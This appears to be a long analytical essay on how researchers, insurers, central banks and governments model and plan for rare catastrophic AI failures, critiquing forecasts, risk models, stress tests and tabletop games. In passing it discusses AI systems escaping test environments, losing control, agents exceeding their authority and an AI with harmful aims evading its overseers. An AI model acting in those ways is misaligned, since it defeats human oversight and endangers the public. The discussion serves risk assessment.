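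An interval of three percentage points is remarkably narrow for a forecast reaching to 2070. It is this narrow because the simulation draws its 23 inputs independently, so inputs that are too high in a run offset others that are too low. Real errors would cancel less. Alignment techniques, for example, protect three of the six routes, and if they turn out weaker than expected on one route, they will probably be weaker on the other two. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, moving just the six starting probabilities up or down together takes the result from 8.2% to 17.9%. If all 23 inputs rose and fell together, the same published ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%. The true degree of dependence lies between full independence and all inputs moving together, but nobody has measured it.

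The ranges are also too narrow for the evidence behind them. The assumed 50–70% chance that an AI system escapes from an isolated test environment comes largely from accounts of a role-playing game in which one person pretends to be an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. For many other inputs, according to the notes, no source gives the figure. Some inputs even come from experts' estimates of the overall risk, so the preprint's reported agreement with expert opinion is partly circular. For example, the 18% starting probability for power-seeking is inferred from a survey's 5% median for extinction.

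Its estimate of severity contains a plainer mistake. It gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if humans lose control, and treats this as evidence that safeguards would usually limit the harm. But the formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the figure is about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds the scores of six consequences that can occur together. The diagram may still help a planner see which safeguards protect several routes at once, but the interval is a very poor measure of how much anyone knows.

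### Attack chains, causal networks and hazard checklists

Other researchers are building models with more transparent sources for their numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two of the leading proposals.

Murray and colleagues proposed scenario-based risk estimation in 2025. The modeller chooses representative combinations of attacker, target and method, and divides each attack into steps. Historical data provide a baseline for the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the resulting damage. Experts then use an AI model's results on relevant tests to estimate how much the model would change each of those quantities. Monte Carlo simulation combines their estimates into a figure for yearly damage, with an uncertainty range.

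Suppose that criminals make 50 attempts a year to break into hospital networks, that each attack has four steps with a 50% chance of success at each, and that a successful attack causes $4 million in damage. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.5⁴, or about 3, and the expected damage is $12.5 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success at each step to 60%, the expected number of successes rises to about 13 and the expected damage to about $52 million. Together the two changes roughly quadruple the damage, though neither looks dramatic on its own. The model also helps identify where a defence would do the most good, because reducing the chance of success at one step reduces the expected number of successful attacks in the same proportion.

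The other proposal, from an earlier paper by Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Whether an attack succeeds might depend on the attacker's skill, the help an AI model gives and the hospital's defences. If a new test shows that the model gives less help than expected, the modeller enters the result and the network updates every probability that depends on it. The output is the chance that an AI-enabled threat crosses a limit set by a regulator, which might then demand an audit or a pause in deployment.

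These tables grow quickly. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poorly suited to a selling spiral among AI trading agents. A modeller would have to divide the spiral into time steps or simulate it agent by agent.

Both proposals start from threats already chosen for study. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) instead start from the AI system, adapting the probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear engineers use. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through a structured list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from each of these to possible harms, and backward from harms to whatever would make them possible. They then record their assumptions and express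 the risks in broad bands, which avoid false precision when the evidence is weak. This search can find hazards that no scenario writer had considered, but it may still miss a hazard that fits none of the categories.

The choice of method has legal consequences in Europe. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks providers of the most advanced models to both model and estimate systemic risks. It calls for "state of the art" modelling methods but does not define the term, and experts have not agreed on a definition. A company could therefore submit a fault tree with an implausibly narrow interval, and a regulator who objected would have no agreed standard to cite. The duty also covers only the systemic risks identified under the code's own list, which leaves out shared outages. The workshop's report has a similar gap, since it concentrates on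 cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some forms of loss of control.

Many of the workshop's concerns apply to all these methods. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections between inputs is laborious, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. A large model can also need so many poorly supported guesses that a simpler one is more reliable.

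No one can yet test models of catastrophic AI failure against the events they describe, but Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the models. If a model assumes that AI makes novice hackers twice as likely to complete one step of an attack, researchers can run a controlled trial of that step. This is probably the best check available, though it would not reveal a missing step or a wrong assumption about how often people attempt the attack.

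Modellers could also use language models in place of human experts, who are scarce and expensive. Some research has found that the models' estimates correlate well with people's. The workshop participants were interested but wary, partly because the method relies on AI systems to judge the risks of AI systems. Correlation is also a weak test here, because a language model that put every probability at ten times the human experts' figure would correlate perfectly with them but be useless for setting a limit.

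Jackson and colleagues favour running several models with different structures. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same safeguard higher, and a planner with a fixed budget may need only the ranking. This is good advice as long as the models' rankings do not depend on the same assumption.

They also warn that a model covering only some of the possible scenarios may give a lower bound on the total risk. This holds only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high. A modeller who overestimates ten familiar risks and misses an eleventh could end up above or below the true total.

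### Events missing from the list

A model can assign probabilities only to events its builders have included, as catastrophe modellers learned when the levees failed in New Orleans. The list of possible events is much less settled for AI failures than for storms.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) connects the lack of precedent with what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can happen that is worse than what has already happened. The name comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who remarked that a man takes the largest river he has seen for the largest there is. The paper divides events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. It proposes moving events out of the unimagined group by writing stories about them before they happen. Trond Undheim's 2024 scenarios of cascading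 risks were an early attempt at such writing. Dark speculation adds a regular exchange between writers and insurers.

In each round, an agency such as a public body, an insurer or a charity writes one detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what, in what order and in what circumstances. Underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, then estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency adds their figures to its running estimate of the total risk, publishes the result and writes another account. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that really happen.

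A good scenario includes a point at which someone could have prevented the loss. In one example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A system that detected the original request and alerted the security services could stop the attack well before the terrorist reached the subway. Planners can use this even if the underwriters' estimate of the attack's probability is badly wrong.

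### Adding up imagined losses

To combine the underwriters' answers, Carpenter and colleagues start from a formula common in insurance, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, Z₁ is the loss from the first, Z₂ is the loss from the second, and X(t) is the total loss. Catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and one catastrophe does not change the probability of the next. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year.

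Suppose one kind of AI outage happens once in ten years on average and costs $2 billion each time. The expected loss is $200 million a year, but about 37% of decades will contain no such outage. After one of those decades, an analyst who estimates the rate by dividing the number of past events by the number of years would put the risk at zero. A careful statistician would instead give an upper limit on the rate. Carpenter and colleagues have the simpler method in mind, and many organisations probably do use it.

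They compare their own estimate, which adds observed and imagined risks together, with that of an analyst who does not speculate and so notices only a fraction π of each imagined risk. The difference is

bias = Σ (πₖ − 1) × λₖ × ξₖ

where the sum runs over the imagined risks, and λₖ and ξₖ are the underwriters' estimates for risk number k. Because π is less than 1, the bias is always negative: the analyst who does not speculate always gets a lower total.

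This result is less informative than it looks because Carpenter and colleagues measured the bias against their own estimate, not the real risk. Suppose that observed risks cost $100 million a year and underwriters put the imagined ones at $300 million. Ignoring the imagined risks then gives a "bias" of −$300 million. But if the underwriters' frequencies are ten times too high, the imagined risks really cost $30 million and the true total is $130 million. Ignoring them therefore gives an error of $30 million, while using the underwriters' estimate gives an error of $270 million.

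Carpenter and colleagues consider errors by underwriters, but their main treatment assumes these errors average out to zero. This is the assumption that most needs evidence, because no catastrophe has occurred to correct the estimates. They also write that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. That is true for finding weak points, but the example shows that it can be false for estimating losses.

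Alarmism is a separate concern, because a frightening story could push the estimated risk over a limit at which a regulator bans or delays an AI system. The main proposed protection is to keep the scenario writers apart from the underwriters, who have no stake in the story and can assign it a very low frequency. This is sensible, since insurers are used to being sceptical, but it works only if the underwriters have some basis for their scepticism. They mostly lack that basis for advanced AI, though they have it for fires and storms.

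Underwriters can estimate a scenario's losses much better when they know the place, the time and the number of people affected, but each added detail makes that exact event less likely. An attack on a particular subway line at 7:30 on a particular February morning has almost no chance of happening, though the chance of a similar attack somewhere may be meaningful. The agency must therefore say which family of events a scenario represents before anyone assigns it a frequency. If two families overlap, adding their expected losses counts some of the damage twice.

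### What the formula assumes about very large losses

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite, which is certainly true for an insurance policy with a maximum payout but less obvious for society. Some heavy-tailed distributions have such large extreme losses that their average is not finite, and the estimate λ × ξ is then meaningless. The world's total wealth caps losses measured in money, but the estimated average can then depend heavily on where the modeller sets the cap and how quickly losses below it become rarer as they grow.

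Their proofs also use a moment-generating function. For a random loss Z, this is the average value of e^(sZ) as a function of the number s. Its slope at s = 0 gives the average loss, and its curvature there helps determine the variance. For positive s, e^(sZ) grows so fast with Z that the average is finite only if large losses become rare at least exponentially fast. Perrier uses the lognormal and Pareto distributions for AI failures, and both fail this condition, although they are standard choices for severe losses.

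Whenever the average is finite, the expected loss is still λ × ξ, even without a moment-generating function, so the comparison of averages still holds. The comparison of variances needs a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack even when their average is finite. Carpenter and colleagues are right that researchers have developed related models for extreme losses, but their own proofs do not cover all of those cases.

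The assumption that catastrophes arrive independently is doubtful. Once attackers discover a new weakness, several attacks may follow within days, and damage to a power grid can disrupt financial markets. Expected losses can still be added together if every rate is right, because the average of a sum does not depend on whether its parts are connected. But the chance of a ruinous year can be much higher than it would be if catastrophes were independent, and insurers and governments usually need to know that chance.

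Adversaries could also respond to the scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues note that criminals may learn from published ones, and that an AI system with harmful aims might choose an action its overseers have not prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios private. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to correct a bad estimate, and the method has few other ways to correct one.

Their rule for when to stop has a similar problem. The agency should write another story as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. But the benefit depends on how serious the next unimagined catastrophe is, which the agency cannot know before imagining it. In practice, a fixed yearly budget may work just as well.

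### The Atlanta car bomb and the data centres of Virginia

A smaller version of the exercise already exists in the United States. The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with private insurers. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the program introduced a "data call" in 2016, in which the Treasury Department describes one imaginary attack a year and asks insurers what it would cost them.

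Carpenter and colleagues take their main example from one of these requests. In the scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named corner in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, releasing radioactive caesium that the wind carries about ten kilometres north-east. The Treasury asks each insurer to estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injuries to workers inside the contaminated area, and tells insurers what medical costs to assume for those workers. An insurer can add up what it would owe under its policies in the listed districts.

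The request is mainly for loss estimates, and the passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote includes no question about how likely the bombing is. Dark speculation also needs an estimate of frequency. The Treasury's experience shows that insurers can estimate the losses from an event that has never happened when someone describes it in enough detail, but not that they can estimate its probability, which is harder for most AI failures.

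A more recent scenario comes closer to a systemic AI failure. Recamara (2026), in *TRIA has never paid a claim*, reports on a Treasury scenario in which a hybrid cyberattack on data centres in Virginia causes $14.6 billion in insured losses. About 88% of that, nearly $13 billion, falls in a category of insurance that the terrorism programme was not designed to handle. If such an attack happened once in 200 years, the expected insured loss would be $73 million a year, and if it happened once in 2,000 years, $7.3 million. The gap in the programme is the same at either frequency, and Congress or the insurers could close it without knowing how often such an attack would happen.

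Carpenter (August 2026) proposes that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The proposal is strongest if the government begins, as the Treasury does, by asking about losses. It could describe a three-day outage at one large AI provider and ask insurers what they would owe to hospitals, banks and other clients. The answers would understate the harm to society because they would leave out uninsured harm, such as the suffering of patients who were treated too late. To answer, each insurer would also have to find out which of its clients depend on that provider. An insurer can look up addresses to estimate its losses from the Atlanta bomb, but few insurance policies are likely to record which AI model a client uses.

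## How do governments, central banks and companies plan with extreme scenarios?

Scenarios are useful when they help planners decide how much fuel to store, which backup to pay for, or when to call in extra staff. With a large set of scenarios, planners can do much of this by computer. They run the existing plan against every scenario and look for conditions shared by the runs in which it fails. Planning for AI failures rarely includes this analysis, because most of it relies on a few scenarios written by hand.

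### From failed runs to fuel and nurses

Suppose a hospital uses an AI service to sort arriving patients by urgency. If the service goes down, four nurses sort patients by hand, and the plan fails if patients wait more than an hour for a nurse. A modeller simulates 1,000 emergencies with different outages, power cuts and numbers of patients, and the plan fails in 120 of them.

In 90 of those 120 failed runs, the AI service was down for more than 12 hours while arrivals were more than a third above normal. The modeller also has to check the 880 runs in which the plan worked. If only 10 of them had the same two conditions, the pattern is real, because the conditions were present in 75% of the failures and 90% of the runs that met them failed. Without this check, the modeller could mistake a condition that is common in all runs, such as the day being a weekday, for one linked to failure.

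The modeller can then rerun the failures with a different plan. Eight nurses might prevent 78 of the 90 failures and ten nurses might prevent 80, so the hospital trains eight. If the extra nurses need three hours to arrive, the hospital has to call them by the ninth hour of an outage. That makes the ninth hour a trigger, a condition that starts an action without further debate. Of the other 30 failures, 22 might be power cuts that outlast the generator's 48 hours of fuel, and a 72-hour reserve might cover 15 of those.

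The modeller can find these weak points without knowing how often such emergencies happen, as with the refrigerated depot behind the blood shortages. Whether to pay for eight nurses is harder to decide, because the hospital has other uses for the money.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for planners who cannot agree on probabilities. Planners compare several plans across many futures, look for one that performs acceptably in most of them, and work out what would have to be true for another plan to be better. The table includes only three futures for the hospital, with invented costs in millions of dollars that include the harm to patients.

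| Plan | No long outage | The hospital's AI provider fails | Both AI providers fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Pay for a second AI provider | 1 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| Train extra nurses | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A plan's regret is the difference between its cost and the cost of the cheapest plan for the same future. Training nurses has a regret of at most $2 million in any future, while each of the other plans has a regret of at least $8 million in some future. But a planner who always picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret may be basing the choice on a single far-fetched future.

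Finding the probabilities at which the choice changes is more useful. Over the period that these costs cover, training nurses is cheaper on average than the current plan if the total chance of a long outage is above 22%. If there is a 20% chance that only the hospital's provider fails, training nurses is also cheaper than adding a second provider once the chance of both providers failing exceeds about 13%. The managers then only have to agree on whether the chances are above or below these figures. That is easy if their estimates of the chance of a long outage are 30% and 60%, but not if they are 5% and 50%.

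Economists have applied similar methods to AI. According to a 2025 RAND newsletter, its researcher Tobias Sytsma compared automation policies across thousands of modelled futures, looking for ways to promote growth while limiting inequality. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies at levels of disruption ranging from mild to the near disappearance of human work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which people with low incomes receive money from the tax system. Both studies examine changes in employment rather than a sudden failure of shared services.

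Reverse stress testing starts from a failure and works back to what could cause it. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators began requiring banks to identify what would make their business unviable. In the hospital, suppose each nurse can sort 10 patients an hour and 30 patients usually arrive each hour. Four nurses can handle 40, so the plan fails if arrivals rise by more than a third or if two of the four nurses are missing. The manager can then look for events that could both take down the AI service and keep two nurses at home, such as a regional power cut. The computer search that turned a simulated Hurricane Fiona towards the US coast applied the same idea to weather.

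This method doesn't require probabilities, but people using it can always find some way for a plan to fail, so someone still has to judge which failures are worth spending money to guard against.

### Rehearsing heat that nobody remembers

Weather researchers have come closest to giving emergency planners an ensemble they can use directly. *Storylines of Unprecedented Extremes in the Southeast United States* (Masukwedza, Clark and colleagues, 2025) uses a large set of weather simulations, much as UNSEEN does, to find places where people's experience is a poor guide to current risk. It compares how fast extremes are becoming more common with what residents lived through between 1981 and 2021, and sorts its case studies into four groups: "sitting ducks", "recent rarity", "living memory" and "fading memory".

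Places are especially vulnerable when extremes are increasing quickly and the worst event people remember is no longer very unusual. By 2021, the climate of Montgomery County, Alabama, had changed so much that its worst temperature extreme of the previous four decades could be expected about once every 13 years, which means a chance of about 55% of at least one such event in a decade. If the county prepares only for the worst heat it remembers, it will be unprepared for a worse event.

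For these places, Masukwedza and colleagues offer simulated events more extreme than any on record for use in disaster exercises. Officials could take one of the simulated heat waves and check whether the ambulances, cooling centres and power supply would cope. Because each event comes from an ensemble, they can also estimate how rare it is, which they cannot do with an invented scenario. The ensemble cannot show whether officials who rehearse such an event respond better to a real one. Testing that would require comparing places that held the exercise with places that did not.

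### One worst case for each risk

National governments usually plan for a much shorter list of scenarios. For each threat in its national risk assessment, the UK government describes a "reasonable worst case", the most severe version that is still plausible after planners exclude highly unlikely ones. Officials then rate its likelihood and its harm. This approach takes few resources and lets hospitals, police and local councils plan for the same event.

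Planners who use a single scenario cannot look for conditions that many failures share, and their plan may not suit a milder but different event. British pandemic plans before Covid-19 centred on influenza. In 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

Researchers have applied the British method to AI in Australia, which has no national risk assessment. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that 64 experts assessed five threats: AI agents that are incompetent or untrustworthy, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models that anyone can download and modify, easier access to dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons, and AI labs losing control of a model. For each threat, they estimated how severe the harm might be and the chance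 of more than nine deaths or $20 million in economic costs within five years.

They ranked access to dangerous capabilities first, with a 40–50% chance. If it happened, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion in economic damage a year in Australia. They put the chance of harm from a loss of control at 10–20%. Depending on the threat, 78–93% of them rated current government measures inadequate.

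The Strategist compares these results with British ones and finds that a loss of control is similar to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the British likelihood is for one severe scenario, while the Australian one covers any harm above a fairly low threshold. An AI agent that wiped a large company's records could cost $20 million, which would count towards the Australian likelihood despite being far less severe than a pandemic. Asking the experts for the chance of harm exceeding each of several levels would allow a fairer comparison and give planners a rough exceedance curve.

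The experts' five threats also leave out some of the failures that matter most for resilience. For example, a provider that hospitals and banks share could have an outage without an incompetent or disobedient agent, a misused model, or a lab that has lost control.

### The Bank of England and its critics

Financial regulators have paid more attention to shared providers. The Bank of England has some of the most detailed public plans for AI scenarios, partly because Parliament has pressed it to act. The House of Commons Treasury Committee called the Bank's approach to AI in finance "wait and see". The committee wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause.

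The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), rejecting the criticism but agreeing that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable. The Bank was analysing various ways AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover them. It was also adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. A joint group of firms and authorities had already published two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. The Bank was working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents and find out when they might all sell at once.

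Breeden could fairly argue that the Bank was doing more than waiting, but in April most of this work was preparation for tests, and the committee had asked for actual tests. The committee had also urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. The Treasury had not designated any by the date of the letter.

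In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) described the Bank's experiments with Germany's central bank and the innovation hub of the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of a trading agent's design lead to herding. The researchers could also use the simulations to test remedies, including changes to the goals developers give the agents. By November the Bank and the BIS hub were running Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the project but reports no findings.

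Simulated markets are useful for comparing designs because researchers can expose different agents to the same fall in prices. To estimate the danger in a real market, they would also need to know which agents firms use and how much money those agents control. A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026 provides some of this information. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Because these are shares of firms rather than of trading, a few very large funds, if the 2% included them, could affect the market more than all the other firms.

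The Bank of England now expects shared technology to make bad events more likely to coincide. Its *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. The report's summary also describes a growing risk that several weaknesses in the system will fail at the same time.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include a scenario about the most capable AI models. The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services. In October 2026 the financial industry simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider, and the authorities planned a December rehearsal of their own response to several simultaneous AI incidents. The industry seems to take the threat seriously. In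 a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

The 2027 test meets only part of the committee's request because it covers cyberattacks and interrupted services, while the committee was worried about market shocks. The Bank can study those with its system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how banks, investors and asset managers affect one another. Officials have discussed AI turmoil as the subject of the next one but had made no decision by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies. This tests what firms would lose on their AI investments but reveals little about what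 would happen if the AI tools they use all made the same mistake.

### Games and company exercises

Tabletop games can involve real people making decisions under pressure, which simulations of AI failures mostly lack. In RAND's "day after" games, officials, business people and others work through a crisis that advanced AI has caused. *"Day After" AGI Games* says RAND's researchers have run hundreds of these games. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

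*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. One scenario was about an economic crisis and the other about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. The researchers conclude that this could overwhelm existing safety nets.

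In the 26 games, 26 groups of people reacted to only two scenarios. The games can therefore show which decisions groups find difficult, but not how those difficulties would change in a different crisis. The players' agreement is also weak evidence about AGI, because a group that spends an afternoon in a simulated economic crisis caused by AI will naturally worry about jobs. Their observation that nobody has a plan for paying millions of newly unemployed people is more useful, since officials can check it.

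*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier set of RAND games about a more sudden emergency. Players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. Governments could provide all three without first agreeing on how likely a robot insurgency is.

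Companies have taken part in simulations of extreme scenarios for some time. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes the first exercise in which US officials, AI companies and security firms jointly simulated a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants thought such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack.

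More recently, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately preparing for the political consequences of a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

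According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that companies can influence the laws that follow a disaster. Companies have good reason to prepare for that, but such preparation does little to keep a city's water running. Knowing what the companies would do for hospitals and banks in the first hours of an outage would be more valuable for societal resilience.

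### When a scenario becomes evidence

Sean Lawson, who has studied thirty years of similar exercises about cyberattacks, thinks the format itself misleads people. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) argues that journalists treat a disaster scenario as evidence of the threat. They infer that a catastrophe must be likely because serious people are rehearsing for it, though the rehearsal adds no new facts about it. Lawson also compares company exercises to marketing aimed at Congress.

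One of Lawson's examples is a 1996 RAND study of a "day after" game in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. Iran and the United States are now at war, and Lawson judges that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

This history is weaker evidence than his main argument. An attack with a 1% chance each year has about a 74% chance of not occurring in thirty years, so its absence does not prove that planners were wrong to consider it. Better defences may also have helped prevent one. But the confusion he describes does occur, and it can happen without any dishonesty. An organisation runs a game that assumes a severe crisis, the players find the crisis severe, and the result is reported as a sign that society is in danger.

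RAND's Rich Girven gives the planners' best answer when he says, "The goal is not prediction but preparedness." He says the games are meant to identify the decisions, capabilities and plans that a crisis might require. Lawson partly agrees. He thinks people should make contingency plans even when they don't know what will happen, and he notes that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic.

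Girven's answer is convincing when an exercise produces something people can check, such as a generator with too little fuel or two agencies that each expected the other to take charge. It does not cover claims about how soon or how likely the event is. The industry insiders who expect a major event within a year may have good reasons, but their companies' exercises don't support that forecast. The RAND summary also goes beyond preparedness when it warns that disruption from AGI could outpace "every tool the government currently has to respond". The games can show that players ran out of tools in the crisis RAND designed, but estimating how fast a real disruption would move requires other evidence.

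### How planners assess resilience

A government can also plan by assessing how well its society would cope with many different shocks. In 2025 researchers proposed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which uses indicators to measure a country's vulnerability to AI-related harm, its capacity to cope with that harm, and its capacity to adapt afterwards. For a payments failure, indicators might include the share of shops that accept cash, the number of days banks can operate by hand, and how quickly regulators can change the rules after an incident.

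Indicators help planners compare countries and notice neglected areas, but a good average can hide a single weak point. For example, a country may have plenty of hospital generators that all depend on fuel from one depot, whose pumps need electricity. A stress test is more likely to find that depot because it traces how a failure spreads. Planners could use indicators to decide where to run the test.

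RAND has also made an economic case for resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Because companies are adding unpredictable AI agents to such systems, Jackson thinks planners should expect frequent AI accidents, most of them far short of a national catastrophe. He uses four hypothetical futures between great abundance and disaster, which differ in how much the costs of these accidents reduce AI's benefits.

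Brian Jackson's central claim is that a country which adopts AI later but handles accidents better could end up ahead. Suppose AI is worth $100 billion a year to each of two countries. The first loses $40 billion a year to accidents, and the second starts two years later but loses only $20 billion. The second country's total net gains catch up in year eight. If it loses $35 billion instead, they catch up in year 26. Jackson suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could be enough, but technology and competitors would change many times in 26 years. His argument is much stronger if accidents are expensive and countries differ greatly in how well they limit them, but nobody has yet measured either.

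He draws on civil defence and on preparations against terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and argues that individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and local governments can all contribute. Much of what they could do would also help in a storm or a cyberattack.

### Preparing for lost payments or power, whatever the cause

Emergency planners often prepare for a consequence without settling its cause. If card payments stop for three days, people need cash, shops need a way to record debts, and pharmacies need to keep dispensing medicine. These needs are much the same after a flood, a software error or an attack by AI agents, so planners can add up the chances of all the causes. If five independent causes each have a 1% yearly chance of stopping payments for three days, the total is about 5%, and a preparation that looked too expensive for any one of them may be worth its price.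 This is also a practical reply to Lawson, because a town can justify a cash reserve without frightening anyone about AI.

The cloud exercise of October 2026 is a good example of the approach. A bank that practised working without its cloud provider also learned something about losing an AI service that runs on the same servers, without needing a theory of how AI fails.

The cause of a failure still matters when it affects whether a backup will work. After a flood, a bank can switch to a second data centre in another city, but switching won't help if the fault is in an AI model that runs in both. If the cause is an attack, the attacker may wait for the bank to restore its service before striking again. A plan for lost payments should therefore include at least one scenario in which the backup fails for the same reason as the main system.

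Preparing for lost services also does not protect against a service that keeps running but gives wrong answers. When many employers' AI agents misread the same kind of foreign employment record, there is no outage, so triggers based on hours of outage are not met. To catch the error, employers would have to recheck a sample of refusals by hand while everything appears to be working, and compare their results with one another.

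## Can an AI model's failure rate be measured when failures are very rare?

A modeller simulating a hospital or bank that relies on an AI model needs an estimate of how often the model fails badly. If it fails once in a hundred runs, a tester can estimate the rate by running it a few thousand times and counting the failures. Many of the failures that worry planners are so much rarer that the tester will usually see none in that many runs.

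### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs a model n times, with each run independent of the others, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n runs with no failures, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million clean runs. If one of those runs fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second failure, to reach the same bound.

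Published tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 930.

If a model is used a billion times a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per use happens about once a day. A tester would need three billion runs without a failure to show in advance that the model fails less often than that.

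### The 1993 argument about critical software

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because it would take far too long. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems of the time had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Showing this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years, and testing would have to start again after any change to the software.

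Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these also require too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write the same program, so that one version can take over if another fails. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But confirming that they fail independently takes as much testing as confirming the one-in-ten-billion figure directly.

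Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise found that the requirements for critical software often lay near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. Later work has looked for evidence other than test counts. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, pair a highly reliable channel with a second, different one, and reason about the pair without measuring how far the two channels' failures depend on each other. The number of tests needed to demonstrate a given failure rate has not changed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical category of software, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

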